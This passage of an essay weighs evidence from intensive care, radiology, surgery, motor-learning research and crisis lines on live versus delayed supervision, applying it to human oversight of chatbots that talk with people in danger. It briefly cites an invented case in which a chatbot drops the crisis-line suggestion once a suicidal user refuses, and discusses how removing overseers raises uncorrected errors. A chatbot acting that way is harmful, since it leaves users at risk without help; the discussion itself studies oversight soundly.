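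On a typical night, the intensivists who stayed in the hospital assessed four new patients and two others. An intensivist on call from home typically took two calls a night, and the fellows (doctors in advanced specialist training) who shared the on-call work took another two. Having an intensivist stay overnight therefore brought a senior doctor to more bedsides, but with no measurable benefit to patients.

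Most of the residents who answered a survey still thought the night intensivists improved care. Unlike many of the Boston residents, they also said the intensivists left them enough autonomy. But only 41 of 91 residents answered, and Kerlin and colleagues admit that they worded the questions favourably.

Kerlin later told Fierce Healthcare (*Patient outcomes unaffected by nighttime ICU docs*) that patients do as well with an attending on call as with one at the bedside. That claim is stronger than the trial supports, because the results for deaths in the unit are compatible with anything from about two fewer per 100 patients to five more. In the paper, Kerlin and colleagues acknowledge that a night intensivist may save a few patients, too few for a trial of this size to detect.

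Other studies had similar results, though most are observational. *An Official American Thoracic Society Systematic Review* pooled this trial with three non-randomised studies and found no association between night intensivists and deaths (odds ratio 0.99, interval 0.75 to 1.29). *Comparing mortality among adult, general intensive care units in England* found no association between the pattern of night cover and hospital deaths after adjusting for patients' risk. The most common pattern was a specialist trainee dedicated to the unit, with an intensivist on call.

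In the Philadelphia comparison, staff also watched the patients every night. Three residents were always on duty, usually with one nurse for every two patients, so trained people could act immediately if a patient stopped breathing. The distant intensivist mainly supplied judgement, which can be given well by phone.

### Scans read at night and checked in the morning

Reading a chatbot's transcripts is more like radiology than like ward rounds. A scan does not change, so a doctor who reviews it in the morning sees everything the resident saw at night.

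Traditionally, residents interpret scans alone overnight and attendings review them the next morning. Bruno, Duncan and colleagues note in *Overnight resident versus 24-hour attending radiologist coverage in academic medical centers* that the morning reviewers are often subspecialists. Waiting for the morning review can therefore bring in more expertise, since one radiologist on a night shift is unlikely to specialize in every part of the body.

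*Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) covers 993 overnight scans at Nottingham University Hospitals in England. Doctors had used the residents' provisional reports to guide treatment during the night. The next morning, consultants (the British equivalent of attendings) disagreed with 144 of the reports, or 14.5%. Most disagreements were minor, but 38 could have affected immediate treatment and another 18 were major, meaning that the resident had missed something critical. These 56 made up 5.6% of all the scans, and in 45 of the 56 the resident had not mentioned the finding at all.

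Dean and colleagues then checked two years of notes and follow-up imaging for the patients concerned and found no documented harm. They partly credit prompt morning review, but accept that their study cannot prove this. The finding is reassuring, but 18 major errors is a small sample. If such errors caused documented harm 15% of the time, about one in twenty samples of that size would still include no harmed patients.

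A larger US study, *The Clinical Impact of Resident-attending Discrepancies in On-call Radiology Reporting*, followed what happened after attendings corrected residents. Of 1,482 disagreements over 17 months, 661 (44.6%) changed the patient's care. These 661 represented 0.62% of all scans, far below Nottingham's 5.6%. Part of the gap is probably because the US researchers counted actual changes in care, while Dean and colleagues counted findings that could have changed it. The US figures also include plain X-rays, whereas the Nottingham scans were all CT or MRI.

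In the US study, attendings classed 12 of the 661 errors that changed care as critical, 384 as time-dependent and 265 as not time-dependent. So probably between 12 and 396 needed correcting overnight, depending on how soon the time-dependent ones had to be corrected. The residents' errors and omissions included 33 cases of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill quickly, and 54 lung nodules, which often need only another scan weeks or months later. The most common change in care was another scan.

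How long an error stays correctable also depends on where the patient is. In the US study, 472 of the 661 patients were still in the hospital or its emergency department, where staff could act on a correction at once. The other 189 had gone home. *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* describes how a resident may read the head scan of a patient with a headache as normal, and a doctor may send the patient home before the final reading, up to 36 hours later, shows bleeding inside the skull. The hospital then has to find the patient and bring them back.

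Sunnybrook, a large trauma centre in Toronto, tried to prevent this by having attending radiologists issue final reports overnight. Previously, residents had worked the nights and attendings had signed off their reports the next day, according to Health Imaging's *Having attending radiologists cover overnight reporting reduces ED imaging callbacks by 90%*. In the two years before the change, 54 of 9,200 and then 61 of 9,543 emergency patients with overnight scans had to return because of something on the images. In the year after, 7 of 9,992 did.

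This was a before-and-after study, so something else might have changed too, but a fall of about 89% is hard to dismiss. The effect on patients' health is less clear. Patients were called back when the morning review caught an error, so moving the final reading to before they leave will reduce callbacks even if every patient who returned under the old system recovered fully. The study shows that faster review let staff correct errors while patients were still at the hospital. Given the earlier callback rate, the change prevented about one callback a week and required an attending radiologist on duty every night.

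The Toronto attendings reviewed finished scans soon enough to act on them, rather than watching residents read them, and residents still issued preliminary reports. Relias Media's *Discrepancies in Overread of Radiology Studies Pose Legal Risks for EDs* also notes that an overnight radiologist allows staff to catch problems before the patient leaves. For a chatbot service, the equivalent would be a person who reads each worrying conversation within minutes of its end, while the user may still be online or reachable by phone.

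Having a senior radiologist nearby may also prevent errors from entering the report. Diagnostic Imaging describes 29,636 studies that residents interpreted with an attending in the building round the clock. Attendings disagreed with 0.5% of the CT reports, compared with 2.4% in earlier published research. Residents may have asked for help with difficult scans before writing anything. The comparison is weak because published rates vary widely between hospitals, from 2.0% to 15.1% for CT alone, according to Dean and colleagues.

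### Operations and other procedures

The strongest evidence for direct supervision comes from procedures, where a resident who misplaces a needle may injure the patient within seconds, before anyone outside the room knows. A 2016 systematic review found that direct supervision of surgery was associated with a 32% lower risk of death (relative risk 0.68, interval 0.50 to 0.93). For other invasive procedures, it was associated with a 67% lower risk of complications (relative risk 0.33, interval 0.24 to 0.46). The reviewers rated this evidence as moderate quality.

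These figures do not show how much of the benefit comes from supervision itself, because hospitals decide which operations a resident may do alone. Supervision will look more effective than it is if unsupervised operations happen more often at night or in emergencies, and less effective if seniors come in for the hardest cases. *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture*, published in June 2026, reports no difference in deaths between supervised and unsupervised operations by residents. Hip fracture repair is common, and hospitals may let residents do it alone only once they can do it well.

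Newer reviews have not resolved the question for other staff. *Structured Clinical Supervision in Perioperative Nursing*, a June 2026 review of nurses who care for patients before, during and after surgery, links supervision to better professional skills but calls for objective measures of safety before anyone draws conclusions about patients.

Even so, the contrast with ward rounds makes sense. A senior surgeon at the operating table can take over in the middle of a mistake, whereas the 1995 study of drug errors found that staff can often catch a wrong prescription before the patient gets the drug. A chatbot's message is more like a surgeon's slip in that the user reads it as soon as it appears, though an overseer may still have time to act before any harm follows.

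### What makes a doctor on call useful

An on-call doctor can supervise many patients at once because most need no help at any given moment. In the interception formula, having a doctor on call can extend coverage well beyond what one person could watch, but this depends on other people noticing trouble. The Philadelphia unit had residents and nurses at the bedside to do that, and a rule that residents should discuss every new admission and critical event with a fellow or an intensivist within an hour.

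Requiring residents to call a senior doctor about every new admission brings in a second opinion even when the resident has no doubts. A policy of calling only when unsure would miss errors made by residents who are confident but wrong, because they would see no reason to call.

A chatbot service that puts a clinician on call has no nurse beside the user. If the chatbot decides when to call, the same misjudgement can cause both a bad message and a failure to ask for help. In the invented case of the woman who lost her job, the chatbot treated her refusal as settling the matter, so it would probably not have called a clinician. A fixed rule could have brought one in as soon as she mentioned ending her life.

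## Whether live correction makes learners dependent

A supervisor who steps in during a session may prevent a mistake, but the trainee then gets less practice at noticing mistakes. Suppose a trainee therapist changes the subject whenever a client starts to cry, and each time the supervisor sends an on-screen message, "Stay with the sadness." The session goes better and the trainee looks skilful. But if the supervisor always spots the problem first, the trainee may never learn to spot it, and may change the subject again when the messages stop.

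Dependence here means that learners perform well while live correction is available and worse without it. This dependence matters most in training, because most therapists and doctors will eventually work without a supervisor watching.

### Taking the help away

The raters in the Potsdam experiment watched trainees while they had help, which cannot reveal dependence. In *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, Schmidt and Bjork (1992) distinguish performance during practice from learning, which they define as a fairly permanent change in what a person can do. Feedback or encouragement can improve performance for an hour without any lasting effect.

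To measure learning, researchers stop the help, wait for its temporary effects to wear off and then test everyone under the same conditions. A retention test repeats the task that people practised. A transfer test uses a new version of the task or a new setting. Both need a comparison group, because people forget skills however they learned them. A drop after live supervision ends suggests dependence only if it is larger than the drop among people who received feedback later.

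A teacher who judges methods only by practice scores can choose the worse one. Schmidt and Bjork describe an experiment in which people memorised names and were quizzed on each name three times during practice. When the quizzes on a name followed one another immediately, people got about 95% right in practice but only 33% half an hour later. When four or five other items came between the quizzes, they got about 43% right in practice and 41% later.

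The learners' opinions may not help much either. In a study of keyboard skills that Schmidt and Bjork cite, people learned least from the practice schedules they liked best, so the Potsdam students' enthusiasm for live supervision is weak evidence that it teaches them well.

### Feedback after every attempt

In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter published the guidance hypothesis, as movement researchers call it. Feedback guides a learner towards the right movement, so people who get it after every attempt should do better during practice. But they may come to rely on it, and then do worse without it than people who practised with less feedback.

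Schmidt and Bjork suggest several ways feedback could make learners dependent on it. Feedback may become part of the task, so that removing it disrupts performance. It may distract learners from how a movement feels, which they will need to judge their own errors later. Or learners may keep adjusting in response to each result and never settle on a stable movement.

Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, tested the idea for the US Army, whose soldiers often get better feedback on a rifle range than in battle. In one experiment, 72 students each made 140 attempts to move a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly 1,000 milliseconds. One group saw their times on a graph after every attempt, while the others saw theirs only after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. The graphs covered each attempt in the set, so the groups differed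 mainly in how long they waited for the information, which makes the experiment unusually relevant to the timing of supervision.

During practice, quick feedback clearly helped. The average error was 22.3 milliseconds in the group with feedback after every attempt, 31.8 with feedback after every 5, 48.4 after every 10 and 52.1 after every 15. The students then made 30 attempts without any feedback, once after ten minutes and again after two days. After ten minutes, the groups did not differ significantly. After two days the order had reversed: the average error was 25.6 milliseconds in the group that had waited for 15 attempts and 50.6 in the group that had never had to wait. (One sentence of the report attaches these two figures to the wrong groups, but the rest of it makes the direction clear.)

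These figures measure how far a student's average time was from the target. On a separate measure of consistency, the groups hardly differed. Students who had received constant feedback could still repeat the movement, but at the wrong speed, "as if they were drifting off target and did not know it". People who had never learned to detect their own errors might perform this way. A therapist with the same problem could run smooth, confident sessions while making the same mistake in each one.

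The result is fragile. The difference after two days only just reached statistical significance, and in a companion experiment with 48 students, those who got feedback on every third attempt did not do significantly better on later tests than those who got it every time.

A supervisor could also start with frequent feedback and gradually reduce it, which researchers call fading. Schmidt and Bjork describe experiments by Winstein and Schmidt (1990) in which one group got feedback after every attempt. The other group got it every time at first and then less often, for half of all attempts overall. The two groups did about equally well in practice, but the faded group did better on later tests, and its lead was larger after two days than after ten minutes. It did better even when the later test included feedback on every attempt. Constant feedback may therefore have left people with a weaker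 skill, not just a dependence on feedback.

### What the pooled evidence shows

The evidence for the effect is weak, although textbooks present it as a basic principle. In *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021) pooled 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found that less frequent feedback had no significant effect on performance during practice, shortly afterwards or later. They also found no significant change in the effect between these times, although the guidance hypothesis predicts one. They judged the studies severely underpowered, meaning that most were too small to detect a plausible effect.

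The pre-registered *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* found little usable data. It identified 74 eligible articles but could calculate effects for only 37 studies, with 1,145 participants. People who had practised with less feedback did better by 0.06 standard deviations on immediate tests and 0.21 on delayed ones. This pattern fits the guidance hypothesis, but chance could easily explain the difference between the two figures. The studies averaged 31 participants, while a study would need more than 350 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.21 standard deviations.

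A small effect may therefore exist, but these studies cannot confirm it. It may also depend on the task. *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?* (Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, 2007), an earlier meta-analysis of 40 studies, found the reversal only with laboratory tasks, with extensive practice, and when people were learning to adjust a feature of a movement such as its speed or force. The slide experiment meets all three conditions, but a conversation with a distressed client is a very different task.

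Some experiments on more complicated movements suggest the opposite, that more frequent feedback improves learning. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, 27 people practised on a ski simulator for two days, some with feedback while they moved. On the third day, without feedback, those who had received it on every attempt performed best, followed by those who had received it on half. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learning an unfamiliar arm movement heard sounds that told them how they were doing. Those who heard the sounds on every attempt later moved more accurately without them than those who heard them on half. By contrast, in the 2024 balance experiment *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, people who got feedback on 67% of attempts improved, while those who got it always, a third of the time or never did not.

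Beginners at a difficult task may need more information than their own senses provide. The ski experiment supports frequent feedback only up to a certain level of expertise. *Bimanual Coordination Learning with Different Augmented Feedback Modalities and Information Types* also cites research in which performance suffered more when feedback stopped if people had practised longer. If both findings apply to therapy, live prompts are safest at the start of training, and supervisors should worry more about a trainee who still gets them in the third year.

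### Stitches, colonoscopies and resuscitation

Research on medical skills compares feedback during a task with feedback afterwards more directly. *Teaching suturing and knot tying skills to medical students* compared students who learned from a computer video, from an expert who commented while they worked, or from an expert who commented afterwards. Immediately after training, these three groups had similar average scores, between 16.1 and 17.0, while a control group averaged 12.7. A month later, the control group's average had fallen to 8.1, and only the students who had used the video or received comments afterwards still scored significantly higher than the control group.

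To show that comments afterwards worked better than live comments, the researchers would need to compare the two expert-taught groups with each other. One group can narrowly pass the threshold for significance and another narrowly miss it with almost the same score, so a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the effect of live comments had worn off.

*Concurrent versus terminal feedback* (Walsh, Ling and colleagues, 2009) compared 30 beginners who received feedback either during or after each of 12 attempts at a simulated colonoscopy. A week later, both groups did equally well on the task they had practised. On a new task, the group that had received feedback afterwards worked faster and got better ratings, while the live-feedback group did significantly worse than it had on the familiar task. Beginners given live feedback could repeat the procedure but had more trouble adapting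 it. This would be a serious weakness in a therapist, since clients present similar problems in different ways.

There is little wider evidence. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles in physiotherapy*, Sattelmayer, Elsig and colleagues (2016) found only four trials that compared feedback during a task with feedback after it. Learners given feedback afterwards scored 0.94 standard deviations higher on transfer tests (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 1.70). They rated every trial in the review at high risk of bias and called the evidence limited. The four trials probably include at least one of the two just described, so the pooled figure should not count as separate support.

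In a study of resuscitation training, *The effects of feedback timing and frequency*, a device gave 68 students feedback either during or after their attempts, on either all attempts or half of them. At follow-up, students who had received live feedback averaged 88.2% if they got it on every attempt and 92.2% if they got it on half. Students who had received feedback afterwards averaged 82.6% and 85.2%, respectively. None of these differences was significant, but they don't suggest that live feedback did harm.

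Teachers of endoscopy disagree about when to give trainees feedback. According to MDedge's *Endoscopy experts review training assessment evidence*, a review team led by Matthew Whitson recommends saying little during the procedure and giving most feedback afterwards. Jonathan Cohen, replying in The Hospitalist's *The foundation of high-quality endoscopy*, says that waiting is not always best and that the teacher must put the patient's safety first. He prefers to stop the action and ask the trainee what the problem is and how to solve it.

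Cohen's approach may avoid some of the trade-off. The supervisor still interrupts before anything goes wrong, but the trainee has to find the error. Finding it takes longer than following an instruction, so the approach would not suit an emergency. On a simulator, the supervisor can let a beginner make the mistake and discuss it later. A supervisor should not do that when the trainee is operating on a patient's bowel or talking with a client who has just mentioned suicide.

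### Therapists after the supervisor stops

No trial of live therapy supervision described so far measured dependence directly, by comparing how trainees performed with live help and after losing it. Smith and colleagues came closest in their trial of drug counsellors, where they kept rating sessions with real clients long after the coaching had ended. If earpiece coaching had made counsellors badly dependent, those trained with tapes should have scored clearly higher in these ratings, but each group scored higher on one measure.

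That is fairly reassuring about severe dependence, though a trial of that size could have missed a milder form, and five coaching sessions may be too few to create a habit. The tape group did better on complex reflections, which is at least consistent with the worry about dependence, since a counsellor who repeats the supervisor's wording does not have to work out what the client implied.

A better test would not be hard to design. In the trial by Weck and colleagues, live supervision covered only some sessions. In a similar trial, raters who did not know which sessions were coached could compare each trainee's coached and uncoached sessions, then do the same for trainees with delayed supervision. Live supervisors would have to choose the coached sessions at random, because otherwise they might attend the hardest ones.

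Trainers do see trainees rely on them. *Live Supervision in Psychotherapy Training* (Böhm, Lindorfer and Sternek, 2026) describes an Austrian programme in which trainees treat one another's real problems in front of about eight fellow students and two teaching therapists. The teachers can step in when a session gets stuck or to prevent a serious mistake. Böhm and colleagues say that trainees understandably want security and are often tempted to treat a teacher's statements as truths or turn them into simple rules.

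The programme tries to counter this by asking trainees to assess their own work in detail before anyone else comments, so that each develops an "inner supervisor". Schmidt and Shapiro tried a simple version of this with the slide task, asking some students to guess their time before seeing it. Guessing made no significant difference to their accuracy ten minutes after practice, although the researchers report some support for the idea from their experiments overall.

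The Austrian trainees also take on responsibility in steps. They begin by giving feedback, later act as co-therapist to a more experienced member of the group, and then lead sessions. US residency rules follow the same principle. Both are forms of fading, but neither is evidence that fading works. Böhm and colleagues draw on their own experience and on interviews with graduates, and have no comparison group. Research on fading live prompts to therapists on a fixed schedule would be useful, since supervisors could fade prompts this way at no extra cost.

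### What carries over to a chatbot

A deployed chatbot does not become dependent in this way. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, normally stay the same while people use it, so an overseer's corrections don't make it better or worse at finding its own errors. The worry about trainees is therefore no reason to avoid live oversight of a chatbot, but related problems do affect the people who run or oversee one.

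A service can mistake the safety of a supervised chatbot for the safety of the chatbot on its own. Suppose a chatbot makes 50 serious errors in 1,000 conversations, and live overseers correct 45 of them in time. The service can truthfully report five uncorrected errors per 1,000 conversations. If it takes this as proof that the chatbot no longer needs watching and removes the overseers, the rate of uncorrected errors will rise to 50 per 1,000.

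Keeping a record of every correction would avoid the simplest version of this mistake. But a correction also changes the rest of the conversation, because a user whom an overseer has calmed down is easier for the chatbot to handle than one who is still in crisis. Records without any interventions, such as those from the 100 consultations at the Boston clinic in which doctors never had to stop the AI, are easier to interpret.

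Developers can test the effect of withdrawing live correction more safely than a hospital can. They can take a conversation up to the moment before the overseer stepped in, let the chatbot continue with a simulated user, and repeat this many times. The chatbot's weights are fixed, so one attempt does not affect the next. Simulated users may not behave like frightened people, so a service should still remove live oversight gradually and keep reading the transcripts.

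Developers may also use overseers' corrections to train the next version. Suppose the chatbot stops mentioning the crisis line once someone refuses to call, as in the invented case of the woman who lost her job, and overseers keep adding it back. The next version may learn to keep mentioning it. It may still miss the warning signs from a man who never mentions suicide but says that he has found a new home for his dog and paid off his debts. The corrections contain no example like his, because no overseer recognised one.

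Overseers miss some errors, and if developers treat every uncorrected message as a good one, the next version can learn to repeat them. A service could reduce both problems by having people review a random sample of uncorrected conversations and by testing the new version on kinds of danger absent from its training examples.

People learn narrowly too. In an experiment that Schmidt and Bjork describe, people pressed a button when a moving object reached a set point. Those who trained at four speeds made larger errors during practice than those who trained at one, but they did better at speeds neither group had seen. This is only an analogy, since chatbots do not learn as people do, but in both cases we can check for narrow learning by testing on cases that were not in the practice.

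The people who work with the AI can become dependent on it as well. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during the examination. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

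This comes close to a withdrawal test, since it compares unaided work before and after a period with help. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period. Heavier workloads or differences between patients might explain some of the fall. The study also cannot show whether the doctors would recover their skill after a few months without the AI.

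For someone who oversees a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is software that highlights worrying messages. An overseer who spends a year checking only the highlighted lines may get worse at noticing dangers the software misses, which is when a human reader is most needed. A service could check for this by occasionally giving overseers transcripts with known errors and no highlighting, then comparing their results with their first month's.

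## Supervisors on shift at crisis lines

Crisis lines are the closest human counterpart to a chatbot that talks with people in danger. Someone who may be suicidal calls or texts a stranger, often a volunteer, while a supervisor is on duty. On a text line, the supervisor can read the messages as they appear, much as a person overseeing a chatbot could.

Two US services have published detailed accounts of how they work. Crisis Text Line is a nonprofit whose volunteers get more than 30 hours of training before they answer texts. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, called the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline until 2022, routes calls, texts and chats to more than 200 independent local centres.

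### From the first text to the emergency call

Suppose the woman who lost her job had texted Crisis Text Line instead of opening a chatbot. According to Crisis Text Line (2020), software first sorts incoming texts by risk, and people at high risk of suicide wait an average of 25 seconds for a volunteer. The volunteer asks what has happened, then whether she has thought of ending her life. If she says yes, the volunteer asks whether she has a plan, has the means to carry it out, and intends to act within the next day or two.

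If the texter answers yes to every question, the volunteer tries to agree a safety plan with her, such as putting the means in another room or contacting someone she trusts. If that fails, a supervisor decides whether to send emergency services. The supervisor can see her phone number, which the volunteer cannot, and uses it to reach a 911 centre near her. Meanwhile, the volunteer keeps texting with her.

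The supervisors are licensed mental health practitioners. Each watches 3 to 20 live conversations on a screen and can step in when a volunteer needs support, according to Counseling Today's *Crisis counseling via text* (2021). Crisis Text Line's job notice *Crisis Counselor Supervisor* adds that supervisors sometimes take over a conversation.

A supervisor who divides an hour equally among 3 conversations can give each one 20 minutes, but with 20 conversations, each gets only 3 minutes. Emergencies can also overlap. Crisis Text Line's *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023) reports that 3% of conversations involve an imminent risk of suicide. If these arrive at random and last as long as other conversations, a supervisor with 20 conversations will have at least two emergencies at once about 12% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a supervisor with 3. Conversations with people in immediate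 danger probably last longer than most, so both figures are likely to be too low.

The 988 centres must ask everyone about suicide. The guide to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* sets two questions: whether the person has thought about suicide in the past few days, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. Counsellors should ask both within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages, because someone who has already made an attempt may need help before the conversation continues.

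The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline's policy (2024) requires every centre to have a supervisor whom counsellors can consult at any hour. It does not set a ratio of supervisors to counsellors or require the supervisor to listen to calls. Local practice may be looser. One centre, Mental Health Minnesota, tells counsellors in its *988 policies and procedures* to judge imminent risk together with a supervisor "if available".

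A 988 supervisor may therefore learn of trouble only when a counselor asks for help, like the intensivist on call from home. A Crisis Text Line supervisor can notice trouble before the volunteer reports it.

### How often supervisors send emergency services

Few crisis line conversations end with an ambulance or the police. In 2020, Crisis Text Line put the share at 0.82%, or about 28 people a day. According to its 2023 report, volunteers calmed 69% of texters at imminent risk during the conversation, leaving just under 1% of all conversations that needed emergency services. At the 988 centres that reported such data for the fiscal years 2020 to 2023, staff sent help on 38,759 of 1,968,317 calls, or 2.0%, according to Drapeau's *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (2024).

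The share varies widely between centres, ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% in a 2007 sample from four of them. Some centres may hear from more people in acute danger, but Drapeau also points out that counsellors and centres interpret "imminent risk" differently.

Sending help too readily has drawbacks. In a 2023 poll that Drapeau cites, 41% of US adults worried that contacting 988 would bring the police, and 40% worried that someone would force them to go to hospital. A person with these fears may never make contact, or may lie when a counsellor asks about suicide. A supervisor can therefore help by persuading a nervous counsellor to keep talking instead of calling 911.

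Volunteers may need this support most. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) draws on reports of 491 calls in which the person answering judged the caller to be at imminent risk. Volunteers acted without the caller's consent, usually by sending emergency services, on 42.7% of their calls, compared with 23.7% for paid staff. Volunteers also got callers to cooperate less often. They may have had harder calls, and the figures don't show how often a supervisor advised them. But the gap is consistent with less experienced people resorting to 911 when they run out of other ideas.

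Under the 988 policy, counsellors should ideally get a supervisor's approval before sending emergency services. An earlier committee considered making approval compulsory, but most members thought this could waste time when a life was at stake, according to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010).

### What researchers heard when they listened in

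In 2003 and 2004, Brian Mishara and colleagues silently monitored 2,611 calls to more than a dozen US crisis centres. Mishara later helped write the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's 2010 policy, which describes what they heard.

In 33 of the calls, a suicide attempt was clearly in progress. Helpers sent emergency services in 6 cases, and in 8 others the caller stopped the attempt. In 9 cases the caller refused help and the helper seemed to accept this. In the remaining 10, the helper did not try to send help or stop the attempt.

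One woman had taken an overdose and told the helper that she wanted to die. Over about an hour she became sleepy and incoherent. When she said that she would probably fall asleep and that would be it, the helper replied, "Ok, go to sleep, call us back." She stopped responding, and the helper hung up.

The monitors heard this live, but their role was only to observe. Sterz and colleagues warn about this kind of oversight, in which people watch without the power to intervene. After two calls in which someone might have died with no apparent rescue attempt, the researchers asked their ethics committee to let them break confidentiality. They proposed to alert emergency services themselves if a life was in imminent danger, they could locate the caller and the centre had not acted.

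Mishara and colleagues could not check what happened after each call or whether callers were telling the truth. However, of the more than 180 calls they first classed as attempts, they kept only the 33 that left no reasonable doubt.

The overdose call is the strongest case for live oversight in these records. A supervisor listening live would have had most of an hour to notice the danger, while a reviewer the next day would probably have been too late. But a supervisor who was only available for questions might not have helped, because the helper did not seem to realise that the call was an emergency. When the Lifeline surveyed its centres in 2007 and 2008, 99% had a supervisor available for consultation around the clock, but only 36% monitored their helpers' work for quality.

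Listening to a small share of calls would not have solved the problem either. In 19 of the 33 attempts, the monitors heard nothing that reduced the danger. These 19 were about one in every 137 calls, and a supervisor who listened to a random tenth of all calls would have heard roughly two of them.

A much more common failure in the monitored calls was not asking whether the caller was suicidal. Helpers never asked in 723 of 1,431 calls, just over half, according to a press account of the research cited in Marginal Revolution's *Suicide help lines* (2007). When callers had suicidal thoughts, helpers asked less than half the time whether they had the means to act on them. Helpers put 72 callers on hold until they hung up, and shouted at or were rude to 76.

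A supervisor who hears one call in which the helper doesn't ask the question might assume that the helper had a reason or needs a reminder. Someone would have to review hundreds of calls from many centres to see that about half of all callers are never asked. Mishara and colleagues listened live, but recordings would have shown the same pattern.

### Testing a remedy on 1,507 calls

In 2013, Madelyn Gould and colleagues published a trial that used silent monitoring to test a training course, Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST). They randomly assigned 17 Lifeline centres to receive the course at different times, so that centres still waiting served as a comparison. Monitors rated 1,507 calls. According to LivingWorks (2013), the company that sells the training, the monitors did not know which counsellors had taken the course, and the counsellors were unaware that anyone was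 listening.

The Suicide Prevention Resource Center's summary *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014) reports that callers who had spoken to an ASIST-trained counsellor were significantly more likely to seem less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful by the end of the call. The counsellors behaved differently in ways the course specifically teaches, such as exploring callers' reasons for living and asking which friends or relatives could support them (LivingWorks, 2016). This makes it more believable that the training caused the improvement.

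The trial shows what a service can learn by having people listen to a large sample of conversations and check them against a fixed list. A chatbot company could test a new set of instructions in the same way, with reviewers who do not know which version of the instructions produced each transcript. The trial is not evidence for or against having a supervisor present, because the monitors did not help anyone during the calls.

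### Acting during the conversation and learning from it later

A supervisor on shift can send help while the person is still talking to the volunteer, who can ask for an address, persuade the person to unlock the door, and stay in contact until help arrives. Someone who reads the transcript an hour later may still have the phone number, but that often doesn't give an exact location, especially for a mobile phone.

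Staying in contact matters because calling 911 doesn't guarantee that anyone reaches the person. LifeNet, a New York crisis line, checked with the ambulance service and found that nearly a third of the emergency rescues it started between 1997 and 2004 did not end with the person going to hospital. It often arranged for a mobile team to visit those who had stayed at home. In the Lifeline's survey, just over half of the centres knew whether emergency services had seen the caller.

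The supervisor can also make a call to emergency services unnecessary. On 192 of the 491 imminent-risk calls that Gould and colleagues studied in 2016, the person answering judged that the danger had fallen enough that the caller didn't need emergency services. A supervisor may make this outcome more likely by suggesting a better question or taking over from a volunteer who is struggling, but only while the conversation is still going on.

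Later review gives supervisors and counsellors time to think. Under the 988 policy, a supervisor must review every case in which staff asked for emergency services, ideally within 72 hours and together with the counsellor. They consider whether the counsellor could have kept the person safe in a less invasive way. That is hard to judge fairly during the call, when staff may fear that the caller will die.

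But this review covers only conversations in which somebody sent for help, so it can find unnecessary rescues but not missed ones. In 27 of the 33 attempts that Mishara and colleagues heard, nobody was known to have sent emergency services, so a review of this kind would have left out most of them, including the overdose call. To find such cases, a centre has to listen to some conversations that nobody reported as a problem. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* did this with 241 calls at ten centres and found that compliance with the rules on asking about suicide varied considerably between centres.

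Later review can also change the rules at every centre, though slowly. Mishara and colleagues' findings helped persuade the Lifeline to write its policy on imminent risk, which required supervisors at all hours and a way to trace callers. The policy became binding on centres in January 2012, about eight years after the monitors heard the calls.

Practice seems to have improved. In a 2007 study by Gould's group, staff reported sending emergency services to 34 of 88 callers (39%) who had done something to kill themselves just before calling. In the 2012 study, staff reported sending them in 76 of 99 attempts in progress (77%). Both figures come from the people who answered the calls, so they are easier to compare with each other than with Mishara's. However, the 2012 study included only callers whom the helper had recognised as being at imminent risk, so the helper in the overdose call might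 never have filled in the form.

### Whether the supervisor makes the difference

Most research on outcomes covers phone lines. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review, covers nine studies of phone lines, and all nine found less suicidal distress after the call. In one recent study, Gould and colleagues interviewed 437 adults who had called the Lifeline, and 88% said the call had stopped them from killing themselves (Psychiatric News' *Majority of Callers Say 988 Lifeline Saved Their Lives* (2025)). People who agree to an interview may be those the call helped most, and nobody can know what they would have done without it.

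There is less evidence on text and chat. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, a 2022 trial of training for chat counsellors, cites only two earlier studies that had tested whether chat lines work. Both found that visitors became less hopeless. It also cites less encouraging research on helplines by Mishara and colleagues, in which suicidal urgency fell in 16% of users, did not change in 76% and seemed to rise in 8%.

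None of these studies compared lines or shifts that had live supervisors with ones that did not, so the good outcomes can only be attributed to the service as a whole, including the volunteer, the training and the fact that somebody answered. The case for having a supervisor on shift rests on what a supervisor can do, and on records of calls in which nobody did those things.

No responsible service would remove its supervisors to measure their effect, but it could learn a lot from differences in how many conversations each one watches. At Crisis Text Line, that number already ranges from 3 to 20. The service's existing records might mislead, because supervisors probably watch more conversations in the evening, when more people text and many are in acute despair. The service could instead randomly assign supervisors to watch, say, 6 or 12 conversations per shift, then compare how often volunteers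 asked all the risk questions and how many minutes passed between someone disclosing a plan and a supervisor opening the conversation.

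## A Boston clinic where a doctor watched every AI consultation

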